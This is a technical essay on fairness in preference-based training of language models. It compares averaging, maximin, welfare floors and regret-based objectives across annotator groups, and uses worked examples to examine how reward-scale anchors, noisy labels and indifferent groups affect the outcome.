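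A theorem in *Who Should We Listen to More?* concerns how to spend a budget for collecting feedback, using a welfare function that raises each person's utility to a power and adds up the results. If exactly one way of spending the budget gives the worst-off person the most utility, the welfare function picks it for every exponent below some negative number, regardless of how much weight each person has. The same thing happens in the example for exponents below −228, even though the majority is 99 times as large as the minority.

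### How the KL penalty limits the price

The KL penalty keeps a training run from choosing freely between X and Y. Suppose X and Y are now two answers to one question, with the same rewards as before, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. The majority starts with an expected reward of 7. The minority is the lowest group whatever the mix, so the maximin objective favors Y, which gives the minority only 0.1 more reward than X. The exact solution multiplies the odds of Y by exp(0.1/β).

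| β | Majority's reward, average objective | Majority's reward, maximin | Minority's gain from using maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.93 | 6.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.00 | 6.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

With β at 1, maximin training costs the majority only 0.1 points relative to the reference policy, because a strong penalty keeps the model from moving far for a small gain. The majority still loses 2 points compared with training on the average, and this loss approaches the full 4 points of the original example as the penalty weakens.

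How large the price is in practice depends on how far groups disagree and on whether one answer can suit them all.

### The price in MaxMin-RLHF's tests

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their seven-billion-parameter model on three datasets, each with two simulated groups, here called A and B. For comparison, they also trained models on a single reward, with groups A and B in ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1. GPT-4 judged answers to 50 prompts according to each group's preferences. A model's win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its answer to the base model's.

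| Dataset | A: best single-reward model | A: MaxMin-RLHF | B: 10:1 single-reward model | B: MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.78 | 57.50 | 45.08 | 60.00 |
| P2 | 55.55 | 54.50 | 45.98 | 56.00 |
| P3 | 58.06 | 57.78 | 45.00 | 55.56 |

Group A lost between 0.3 and 1.1 points, and group B gained between 10 and 15, but these figures use different baselines. Group A's result is compared with whichever of four models scored best for it, which exaggerates the loss. Compared with the 10:1 model alone, group A also gained, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Both groups also did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 1:1 model. Group A lost points in three of the twelve comparisons with single-reward models.

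The test is too small to establish that group A lost almost nothing. With 50 prompts, one verdict changes the win rate by 2 points, and each of group A's losses was smaller than that. The standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Group B's gains are more believable because they are larger and recur in all three datasets. But GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results, so the gains may not carry over to people.

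Win rates also miss the kind of loss that worried Harsanyi. If group A's answers became much worse but still beat the base model's just as often, its win rate would not change. Researchers need a measure of answer quality that shows how much a group has lost.

### Averages and minimums together

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, report such scores for countries in the survey dataset GlobalOpinionQA and for US demographic groups in another, OpinionQA. In one task, a language model assigns a probability to each answer to a survey question, and its score for a group depends on how close these probabilities are to the group's own. In the other, it ranks the answers, and its score rises with each answer it puts in the same place as the group does. All scores run from 0 to 1. A second model predicts the groups' answers, because many countries answered only some of the questions.

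The researchers trained three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B) in three ways. The first averages the groups' rewards, and the second uses only the lowest reward. The third is their method, APPA, which keeps a running average of each group's past rewards and gives more weight to groups that have done badly. A group that is 0.1 behind another gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight, but no group's weight falls to zero. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

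In each cell below, the first number is the average score across groups and the second is the lowest group's score.

| Task, data and model | Average reward | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Probabilities, GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Probabilities, OpinionQA, Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
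| Ranking, GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking, GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Llama's ranking on GlobalOpinionQA is the clearest case of a large loss. Training on the lowest reward raised the lowest group's score by 0.014 and cut the average across groups by 0.075, more than five times as much. On OpinionQA, the same model's lowest score rose by 0.024 and its average fell by 0.041. In the ranking task, training on the lowest reward helped the lowest group in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the average fell in only three of them. For Qwen on GlobalOpinionQA, both the lowest score and the average were much higher than with the average reward, which had not improved that model.

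In every row, APPA had a higher average than training on the lowest reward, and in every row but the last it also had a higher minimum. Its largest improvement over averaging is the 28% that Srewa and colleagues report, from 0.359 to 0.461 for Gemma's ranking. These results are evidence that much of the loss came from ignoring the other groups during training, which wasn't necessary for the worst-off group's gain. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

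### When the worst-off group loses too

In two rows of the table, training on the lowest reward produced a lower average and a lower minimum than training on the average reward. The differences were tiny for Gemma's probabilities on GlobalOpinionQA. For Llama's probabilities on OpinionQA, the lowest score was 0.013 lower. Llama's ranking on GlobalOpinionQA was a worse failure in one respect, because training on the lowest reward left both scores below their levels before reinforcement learning. The average fell from 0.461 to 0.451 and the lowest score from 0.450 to 0.431.

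The fall in both figures means that the training failed by its own standard, though some groups could still have gained. A model that maximised the lowest group's score could not have a lower minimum than the model it started from or a model trained for something else.

Srewa and colleagues suggest that using only the worst-served group's reward discards useful information from the other groups and can stall learning. Another possible reason is that their formula combines the groups' rewards separately for each question. If the minimum is also taken this way, a different group can determine the reward on each question, and training maximises the average of these per-question minimums. The reported minimum is instead the lowest of the groups' overall averages, which is what MaxMin-RLHF maximises. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other.

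### Concern for the worst-off at a low price

Trade-offs can also be very small. *Who Should We Listen to More?* tests its welfare function on simulated people, or personas. The budget covers true preference labels for 20% of the comparisons, and an AI system predicts the rest. A persona's utility is one minus the average squared error of its labels, so it measures how accurately the training data represents that persona, not how much the persona likes the model's answers.

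With everyone weighted equally, changing the exponent from 1 to −5 raised the average utility of the worst-off 10% by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across four datasets. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, with the exponent at 1, had a much larger effect. It raised their utility by 9 to 10 points, but lowered both the overall average and the utility of the worst-off 10%. Lowering the exponent to −5 while keeping the double weight recovered 0.41 to 0.62 points of the overall average and 1.16 to 1.54 points for the worst-off 10%. Here, concern for the worst-off benefited the population as a whole because it stopped the budget from going to favoured personas whose labels were already good.

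An exponent of −5 is mild in this setting because the researchers add 0.5 to every utility before applying the power, and most utilities are fairly close together. A persona at 0.77 gets only about 1.8 times the weight of one at 0.90. This probably explains part of why the effect was small. The differences shrank further after training on the collected data. On the two datasets where the researchers compared four welfare settings, no measure of how well the trained model predicted preferences varied by more than 0.13 points.

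### Setting a limit on harm

A developer can also maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person, instead of choosing an exponent. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this harm-bounded alignment and show how to compute it when people's utilities are linear. Linear means here that each person has a weight for every feature of an answer, such as brevity or formality, and their utility from the answer is the weighted sum of its features.

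For a choice between two answers, let α be the difference in their features and P the probability that the model picks the first. The paper defines the model's impact as the average of α × (P − ½) over all the questions the model will face. This measures how far the model pushes each feature up or down compared with choosing at random. Suppose a model's impact is 0.3 on brevity and 0.1 on formality. Somebody with weights of 2 and −1 on these features gets a welfare of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Somebody with the opposite weights gets −0.5, so they would be better off if the model chose at random.

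Because everybody's welfare is linear in the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, finding the best model becomes a linear programme:

maximise Σ w_n × U_n, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every person n

Here U_n is a person's welfare, w_n their weight in the total and b_n their floor. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum with weights w_n + η_n, where the extra weight η_n is positive only for people who are exactly at their floor. This extra weight equals the amount of total welfare lost when that person's floor rises by one small unit. If the floors rise together in fixed proportions, each further equal step reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

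In the opening example, suppose a model can mix X and Y in any proportion. Raising the minority's reward from 4.9 towards 5 then lowers the average reward by 39.6 points for every point the minority gains. Maximin requires this trade regardless of the size of the loss, whereas a developer who sets a floor can look at the figure and decide to stop at 4.9.

A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice, and some model can always meet it, because a model can choose at random. Higher floors may be impossible to meet for everybody at once. The highest achievable common floor is the maximin value, and setting everyone's floor there gives a maximin solution that also satisfies strong Pareto if every weight is positive. Other floors in the paper limit each person's loss to a set fraction of the best they could get, or equal what they would get under a rule where nobody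 gains by lying. The same method works for groups, with the group's average preference in place of a person's.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, using 2,387 annotators and 15 features. Maximising total welfare without floors left some annotators with welfare below zero, as did ordinary preference training. Floors removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more.

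These guarantees hold only approximately if people care about something the 15 features leave out. The researchers checked one kind of error by letting utilities also depend on the squares of the features. If utilities had that form, a developer who assumed they were linear would lose 4.0% of the achievable welfare on this dataset.

A small number of annotators accounted for most of the welfare that others lost because of the floors. When one of these annotators was removed from the data, that person's floor no longer constrained the model, and everyone else's welfare rose.

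## How can anyone tell which group is worst off?

Every example so far depends on the assumption that one scale measures both groups' rewards. So does maximin, because a developer can't protect the worst-off group without deciding which group it is. Annotators' comparisons show which of two answers a group prefers, but not how satisfied the group is with either, so they don't settle which group is worst off.

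### Levels and differences

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) presents the main result, which is that if no comparisons between people are possible, no way of ranking outcomes can both treat everybody alike and always favour a change that benefits everybody. Kenneth Arrow proved a version of this in 1951 for simple preference orders. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it still holds when there is also information about how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another.

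Sen also worked out which comparisons each rule requires. According to the announcement of his 1998 Nobel Prize, for example, adding up utilities requires comparable differences in utility, while Rawls's maximin rule requires comparable levels. A developer using the sum has to know whether a change benefits group 1 more than it harms group 2, while a developer using maximin has to know which group is worse off.

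We can test what information a rule needs by changing the numbers and checking whether the rule's ranking of outcomes changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out this test, and the table applies it to three rules from earlier sections, assuming positive rewards.

| Change to the rewards | Average | Maximin | Power rule at p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each group | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |
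| Add the same constant for every group | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Take the square root of every reward | Can change | Same ranking | Can change |

The last row shows maximin's advantage. Averaging ranks (1,9) above (4,5), but the ranking reverses if we first take the square root of each number. Maximin ranks (4,5) higher in both cases. The first row shows maximin's weakness, and it is the row that matters for preference training.

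The rules between the average and the minimum don't avoid the problem. The power rule needs a meaningful zero point, which maximin doesn't need. If levels and differences are comparable but zero has no meaning, few rules remain. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem that, for three or more people, a ranking that satisfies equal treatment, strong Pareto and two other conditions must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever the sums differ. Roberts (2006), in a critical study of this approach, notes that the rules it allows must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

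Maximin training also requires the differences between rewards to be comparable across groups, while the textbook rule requires only comparable levels. A model gives different answers with different probabilities, so training averages each group's rewards before taking the minimum. Replacing every reward with its square root would keep the rewards in the same order but change those averages, which could change which group counts as worst off.

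### The missing constant

Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry reward does not change the model's predictions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. When each group has its own reward model, each group also has its own constant, which the comparisons do not determine. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that rewards under different prompts therefore need not be on the same scale.

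In an invented example, a question has two answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. Maximin keeps the 50:50 split because any change would lower one group's expected reward below one half.

Subtracting 1 from both of group 1's rewards makes them 0 and −1. The reward model still predicts that group 1 picks A about 73% of the time, so it fits the data just as well. But group 1's expected reward is now lower than group 2's unless the model always answers A, in which case they tie. Training therefore depends only on group 1's rewards, and A's share rises to e/(1+e), or about 73%, as it would if group 1 were the only group. Adding 1 to group 1's rewards instead would reduce A's share to 27%, as if group 2 were the only group.

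Smaller constants have smaller effects. If c is the amount added to group 1's rewards, A's share is (1 − c)/2 when c is between −0.46 and 0.46. Outside that range, one group's preferences determine the whole result. Training on the average reward gives a 50:50 split whatever c is, because the constant changes every policy's score equally.

A compromise can disappear in the same way. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties that rank three answers in opposite orders, with rewards of 1, ½ and 0. An egalitarian rule picks the middle answer, which gives both parties ½. Subtracting 1 from each of the first party's rewards makes the same rule pick that party's favourite answer, because its lowest reward is then 0, while the middle answer's is −½.

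Collecting more comparisons doesn't show which group is worst off. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. Nobody compares getting answer A as a member of group 1 with getting it as a member of group 2, so nothing connects the two groups' rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that had unlimited data for one prompt and could give every answer any score would rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. If ties count as half a win, these win rates average exactly one half for any group, whether its members love all the answers or hate them all.

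The constants depend on arbitrary details of training. If the last layer of a reward model adds a fixed number to every score, that number cancels out of the loss and keeps its initial value, unless the developer penalises large parameters. Levels can also differ for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave the same response a higher reward under the white and male versions of a prompt. A developer who read those rewards as levels of satisfaction would conclude, without asking other users, that they were worse off.

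Developers can easily overlook the problem because ordinary training doesn't need different groups' rewards to share a zero point. Group relative policy optimisation, for instance, standardises rewards among several answers to the same prompt, which removes any constant added to all of them.

### Consistent choices and strong preferences

Even if a developer could fix the constants, the scale of the rewards would still be a problem. A group that picks its preferred answer 90% of the time gets a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.20, while one that does so 60% of the time gets a gap of 0.41. The second group's gap may be smaller because its members care less, but they may also have read the answers hastily, misunderstood the task or disagreed with each other.

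If Δ is the real difference in satisfaction and s is the amount of noise in a group's choices, the fitted gap is Δ/s. A careful group with Δ = 1 and s = 0.5 has a fitted gap of 2, while a careless group that cares twice as much, with Δ = 2 and s = 2, has a fitted gap of 1.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that how often people choose one answer over another can severely misrepresent the importance of the improvement. People might choose an answer without a spelling mistake just as reliably as they choose a correct dose of medicine over a dangerous one, and the two improvements would get equal reward gaps. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley-Terry model poorly predicted annotators' direct ratings of preference strength. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so developers can't observe these frequencies and have to infer them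 from similar pairs.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences in four datasets. In two of them, about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed mostly in the strength of their estimated preferences and much less in the direction. If people want the same things and a random choice counts as zero utility, the worst-off person will tend to be the one with the weakest estimated preferences. That person may simply have chosen less consistently than the others.

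Dividing each group's rewards by their spread removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how much the groups care. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that naive normalisation can implicitly give some parts of the data more weight when rewards differ in scale or variance. Rescaling also changes the effect of the KL penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the best policy under that penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on that policy as halving β, the penalty's weight.

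### Choosing an anchor

A developer who wants to use maximin has to add an anchor, a situation in which every group counts as equally well off, because the comparisons don't contain one. The next table compares six anchors, using invented numbers. Group 1 picks A over B 90% of the time, group 2 picks B over A 60% of the time, and β is again 1. Each figure in the table is the share of answer A after maximin training.

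| Anchor or measure | Reference policy gives A 50% | Reference policy gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward under the reference policy is 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 50% | 90% |
| Preference loss | 50% | 90% |
| Each group's worst answer is 0 | 40% | 86% |
| Each group's best answer is 0 | 84% | 86% |
| Worst answer is 0 and best answer is 1 | 50% | 77% |

With zero set at the reference policy, a model that doesn't change scores zero for every group. So if training finds the optimum, no group ends up with a lower expected reward than it started with. But setting zero there also means treating the reference policy as fair. Here the groups want opposite things, so any change harms one of them, and the model keeps answering A 90% of the time even though group 2 prefers B.

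Win rates against the reference policy have the same bias towards the status quo, because the new model starts out identical to the reference policy and every group therefore starts at 50%. They also ignore the size of an improvement. Preference loss, as used in direct preference optimisation, starts at 0.69 for every group for the same reason. It doesn't require a zero point for the rewards, but a group can have a low loss and still dislike the model's answers.

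Under the worst-answer anchor, groups count as equally badly off when each gets the answer it likes least, even though one group's worst answer may be insulting and another's only too long. In the table, group 2's rewards run only from 0 to 0.41, so it has the lowest reward over most of the range and training serves only that group. The result also depends on which answers are on the list. If the developer adds an answer that group 1 hates and group 2 barely minds, group 1 appears better off with all the others.

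If each group's best answer is set at zero, a group's distance below zero is its regret, the gap between what it gets and the best it could get. Measuring by regret favours group 1, which has more to lose on the fitted scale. It assumes that people are equally well off when they get their favourites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Daniel Hausman, questions whether it is fair to fix levels by people's most and least preferred outcomes, because a modest person content with cheap food would count as no better off than somebody satisfied only by caviar. Similarly, if a language model writes badly in some language, its best answer in that language may be poor, yet speakers who receive it would count as perfectly served.

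Fixing both ends of the scale removes the effect of consistency and gives the two groups equal influence when the reference policy is neutral. It also assumes that both groups have the same amount at stake on every question. A group that depends on accurate medical advice would have the same range of rewards as a group that only dislikes the tone of that advice.

### What published methods use

Chakraborty and colleagues train on raw fitted rewards, and their published algorithm has no step that sets a common zero point for the groups. Yet they base their objective on Sen's egalitarian rule, which assumes that utilities can be compared. Because their tests measure win rates instead of rewards, the group treated as worst off in training may not be the one with the lowest win rate. Both groups had win rates above 50% on all three datasets, so the lack of a common zero point did no obvious harm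 there, but nothing in the algorithm prevents such harm elsewhere.

Xiong and Singh set every reward's average under a known base policy to the same constant C. They do this because comparisons don't determine the constant, and they don't argue that groups are equally well off under that policy. The value of C doesn't affect maximin, but it can change the outcome of the power rules that the paper also covers. Wang and colleagues also give a technical reason for rescaling. Zhong and colleagues put both parties on a scale from 0 to 1 in their example, and take the parties and their weights as given.

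The random-choice baseline that Wojtowicz and colleagues use still depends on which pairs of answers the developer includes, though it doesn't favour whatever the reference policy already did. They acknowledge that choices such as their welfare floors concentrate power in whoever makes them, and leave open who should make them.

Ramesh and colleagues compare groups' losses instead of their reward levels. Srewa and colleagues use survey scores, which have a fixed top and bottom, so no unknown constant affects comparisons between groups. But using these scores to find the worst-off group assumes that equally accurate predictions serve groups equally well.

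Training can remove even a carefully chosen anchor. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes reward whitening, a standard step that shifts and rescales the rewards in each batch. If a developer whitened each group's rewards separately before looking for the lowest average, every group would average zero and none would be lowest. Whitening after choosing the group avoids this problem but still changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

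A developer who is unsure where to set each group's zero point could repeat training over a range of plausible constants. This is similar in spirit to *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970), which covers the cases between full comparability and none. In the example with rewards of (1,0) and (0,1), if group 1's constant could be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, A's share would lie between 40% and 60%. That range rules out the 73% that group 1 would choose for itself, but it doesn't settle which group a 55% share treats worse.

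## Can a noisy or small group control the result?

A small group with no strong opinions can control a worst-group objective. If its members choose at random, no model can predict their choices well, so the group keeps the highest loss. If they don't mind which answer they get, no model can raise their reward, so the group may keep the lowest reward. In both cases, training concentrates on this group, which it can't help, and neglects people it could help.

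### Random labels and the highest loss

Suppose the annotators in one group choose between answers by tossing a coin. If the model gives the first answer a probability q of winning, the group's average loss is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals log 2 (about 0.693), the loss every group starts with in direct preference optimisation. As soon as the other groups' losses fall, the random group has the highest loss, and this remains true for the rest of training.

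The damage is worst when all groups answer the same questions and the model can't tell the groups apart. Suppose a second group picks the first answer 90% of the time. Raising q from ½ towards 0.9 would reduce that group's loss, but any rise would push the random group's loss above 0.693. Minimising the highest group loss therefore keeps q at ½, and the model learns nothing from the second group, even if the random group is only 1% of the annotators.

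Ramesh and colleagues put the group's label in the prompt, so the model can give even odds for the random group while it learns the second group's preferences. That removes the conflict, but the highest loss is now 0.693 whether or not the model learns anything about the second group, so learning about that group does not improve the objective. How much the model learns then depends on the group weights. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each round multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.01 × loss). If the groups start with equal weights and the second group's loss stays 0.2 below the random group's, all the second group's updates add up to only about 350 updates at full weight, however long training continues.

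Milder noise has a similar effect, because it too raises the lowest achievable loss.

| Share of choices that go the same way | Lowest achievable loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

Suppose the model has a loss of 0.611 for a group in the third row and 0.5 for a group in the first. It can't reduce the third-row group's loss any further, but it could still cut the first-row group's loss by 0.175. A rule that picks the group with the highest loss would still choose the third-row group. Labelling mistakes can create the same problem in a group with clear preferences. If careless clicking reverses a fifth of the labels in a group that chooses the same way 90% of the time, the group appears to do so only 74% of the time, and its lowest achievable loss rises from 0.325 to 0.573.

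Irreducible loss is the part of a loss that no model can remove. Asking people the same question twice would help to show whether it comes from carelessness or real disagreement, because someone who picks between two answers at random repeats the earlier choice only half the time, while someone with a firm preference nearly always repeats it.

### How an indifferent group blocks training

A reward model fitted to preferences chosen by coin toss gives both answers the same reward, as it would for people who have no preference between them. Suppose group 1 values answers A and B at 0 and 0, group 2 values them at 1 and −1, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. Both groups then have an average reward of zero under the reference policy, which is one of the anchors described in the previous section.

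If the model answers A with probability a, group 2 gets 2a − 1 and group 1 always gets 0, so the lowest reward can never be above 0. The reference policy already reaches 0 and incurs no KL penalty, so maximin training stays at 50:50. Group 2 gains nothing, although favouring A would have helped it without reducing group 1's reward. With β at 1 and groups of equal size, training on the average reward would have raised the probability of A to 73%.

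Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem. As long as zero is the average reward under the reference policy, a group that is indifferent to everything gets 0 from every model, so no model can score above 0 and any change incurs a penalty. One such group stops training completely, even if a hundred other groups all want the same change. Win rates against the reference policy have the same problem, because an indifferent group's win rate is always 50%. The result depends on the constant in the reward model. If group 1's rewards were both 3, group 2 would always have the lowest reward and would get what it wanted.

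Groups with weak preferences also limit how much the others gain. Suppose group 1 values A at 0.05 and B at −0.05, so that both groups prefer A. Group 1 has the lower reward whenever A's share is above half, so training optimizes for its weak preference and raises A's share to only 52.5%. Averaging would raise it to 74%.

Few real groups are indifferent to everything. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so a group with no view on cooking can still gain from better answers about law. The problem would be much bigger if a developer took the minimum separately for each prompt, since on most questions some group is likely to have no preference.

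### Subtracting what no model can fix

The natural fix is to compare groups by regret, the gap between each group's result and the best result possible for that group. When results are measured as losses, statisticians call this gap excess risk. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss, and uses a small example to prove that the two rules can produce different solutions.

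The task in their example is to estimate an average. In the first group every value is 0.1. In the second, each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the value, and only two estimates are available, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
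| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO picks 0.6 because the highest group loss is 0.26 with that estimate and 0.29 with 0.3. Minimax regret picks 0.3 because the worst regret is 0.03 with that estimate and 0.21 with 0.6. The estimate of 0.3 is 0.2 away from both true averages, while 0.6 is 0.1 away from one and 0.5 away from the other. Group DRO makes the worse choice because 0.25 of the noisy group's loss comes from the spread of its values, which no estimate can reduce. If every estimate between 0 and 1 were available, group DRO would pick 0.5, the noisy group's average, and minimax regret would still pick 0.3.

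Noise also affects how quickly each method learns. Agarwal and Zhang prove that with squared loss and a convex class of models, their method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They also show that group DRO's error cannot, in general, shrink faster than 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, their method's error would then fall by a factor of 100 and group DRO's by a factor of 10.

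Using regret also fixes the example with an indifferent group. Group 1 always gets the best it could have, so its regret is 0. Group 2 could have had 1 and gets 2a − 1, so its regret is 2 − 2a. Minimising the larger regret plus the KL penalty is therefore the same as training for group 2 alone. With β at 1, A's share rises to e²/(1 + e²), about 88%. Group 2's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.76, and group 1's reward does not change.

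### When regret chooses less well

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which using regret arguably leads to the worse choice. Here it is with their small quantity ε set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Group DRO picks the third model, whose highest loss is 0.51. Minimax regret picks the second, whose highest regret is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the third. The second model lowers group 1's loss by only 0.01 relative to the third, but raises group 2's by 0.5.

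The first model causes this problem even though neither rule picks it. It serves group 1 perfectly, so group 1 has a large regret under both of the others. If the developer removed the first model, group 1's regrets would fall to 0 and 0.01, and minimax regret would pick the third model. It is hard to defend a rule whose choice between two models depends on another model that it rejects, especially one that is useless to every other group. Giving the average some weight helps here, as it did with ties under maximin. If the score is 90% of the highest regret plus 10% of the average regret, the third model gets 0.48 and the second gets 0.50, so the third wins.

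Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting. Small groups are the most vulnerable to overfitting. A large model can memorise a few hundred coin tosses, which brings its training loss for the group close to 0, although the true minimum is 0.693. A developer who subtracted that training loss would calculate a regret of nearly 0.69 for the group, and the noisy group would again control the result. The best loss for each group therefore has to be measured on data held out of training.

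Regret can also miss disagreement within a group. If half the group values two answers at 1 and −1 and the other half values them at −1 and 1, the average reward is 0 for both answers, so the group's regret is always 0. An indifferent group would have the same regret, but here either answer is bad for half of the members. Subtracting irreducible loss is right when the loss comes from careless clicking, but in this case it hides a real conflict.

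### Is there always a single least favourable group?

If one group controls the result, a developer could look for that group and train on its reward alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest this shortcut in an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. The paper is mainly about training a model to be helpful while meeting minimum safety standards. Existing methods alternate between retraining the model and adjusting how heavily each standard counts. Huang and colleagues use a formula to find the right weights first, then train once.

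For MaxMin-RLHF, they assert that the solution always puts all the weight on one group, the least favourable one. To find it, a developer would compute for every group

β × average over prompts of log( average over reference answers of exp(r_g/β) )

and take the group with the lowest figure. The figure is the highest penalised reward that a model trained only for group g could reach.

They give no proof of the assertion, and it is false for the two opposed groups from the previous section, with rewards of (1,0) and (0,1), a 50:50 reference policy and β = 1. The formula gives log((e + 1)/2), or about 0.62, for either group alone. If each group has half the weight, both answers have a weighted reward of ½, and the formula gives 0.5. The opponent in the weighting game chooses the weights that give the lowest value, so the solution is equal weights, which no single group reproduces.

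The shortcut would do worse here than no training. A developer who trained on group 1's reward would get a model that answers A 73% of the time and gives group 2 an expected reward of 0.27. After the KL penalty, its maximin score is 0.16, while the untrained reference policy scores 0.5. The shortcut would also fail without a tie between the groups. If group 2 valued B at 1.1, the formula would pick group 1, but the correct weights would be 57% on group 1 and 43% on group 2.

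The mistake may come from confusing a fixed model with the best one. For any fixed model, the opponent can put all the weight on one group, but the best model often brings several groups level, and keeping it there requires weight on all of them. Huang and colleagues themselves prove that the function they minimise over the weights is convex, or bowl-shaped, so its lowest point can lie between the extremes where one group has all the weight.

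Sometimes one group does determine the result. In the indifferent-group example, the formula gives 0 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 2, and all the weight belongs on group 1. A developer can check whether a group does this by training for that group and seeing whether it still has the lowest reward. If another group has fallen below it, the solution needs a mixture of groups.

The error doesn't affect the main method, which would also work for MaxMin-RLHF if the developer searched over all possible group weightings instead of only those that put all the weight on one group. The search takes little compute because it needs only the rewards of answers sampled from the reference policy. In the safety experiments, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the calculation predicted the trained models' safety improvements well. For a worst-group objective, the same calculation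 would estimate each group's weight before any training. A developer who saw 95% of the weight going to a group with erratic labels could check those labels first.

### Does the lowest-reward group have the highest entropy?

Mukherjee and colleagues, who proposed SharedRep-RLHF, instead claim in a lemma that the group with the lowest reward under the maximin policy is always the group whose ideal model has the highest entropy. A group's ideal model is the one that would be best for that group alone, given the KL penalty. Its entropy is 0 if it always gives the same answer and highest if it spreads its probability evenly across answers.

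If that were true, worst-group training would always serve the group with the weakest preferences. A simple example refutes the lemma. Suppose group 1 values two answers at 5 and 5, and group 2 values them at 1 and −1, with a 50:50 reference policy and β at 1. Group 1's ideal model is 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69, and group 2's is 88:12, with an entropy of 0.37. By the lemma, group 1 is the worst off. But group 2 is actually worse off, because it gets at most 1 from any answer while group 1 always gets 5. Rewards of 5.1 and 4.9 for group 1 lead to the same contradiction, so the example doesn't depend on perfect indifference.

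The proof goes wrong in two places. It starts by writing each group's reward in terms of its ideal model ν_g:

r_g = β log(ν_g / π_ref) + β log Z_g

Z_g, the number that makes the ideal model's probabilities sum to one, differs between groups, but the proof drops it as if it were the same for all of them. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes Z_g but not the ideal model, so entropy contains no information about how high a group's rewards are. The second error is to use entropy as the average of −log ν_g over the trained model's answers, when entropy is the average over the answers of the group's own ideal model. The two averages generally differ unless the models are the same.

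The lemma gives the right group in the earlier example, where one group had rewards of 0 and 0, the other had 1 and −1, and both had the same average under the reference policy. It therefore describes a tendency that holds under one choice of zero point for the rewards, but it is false in general.

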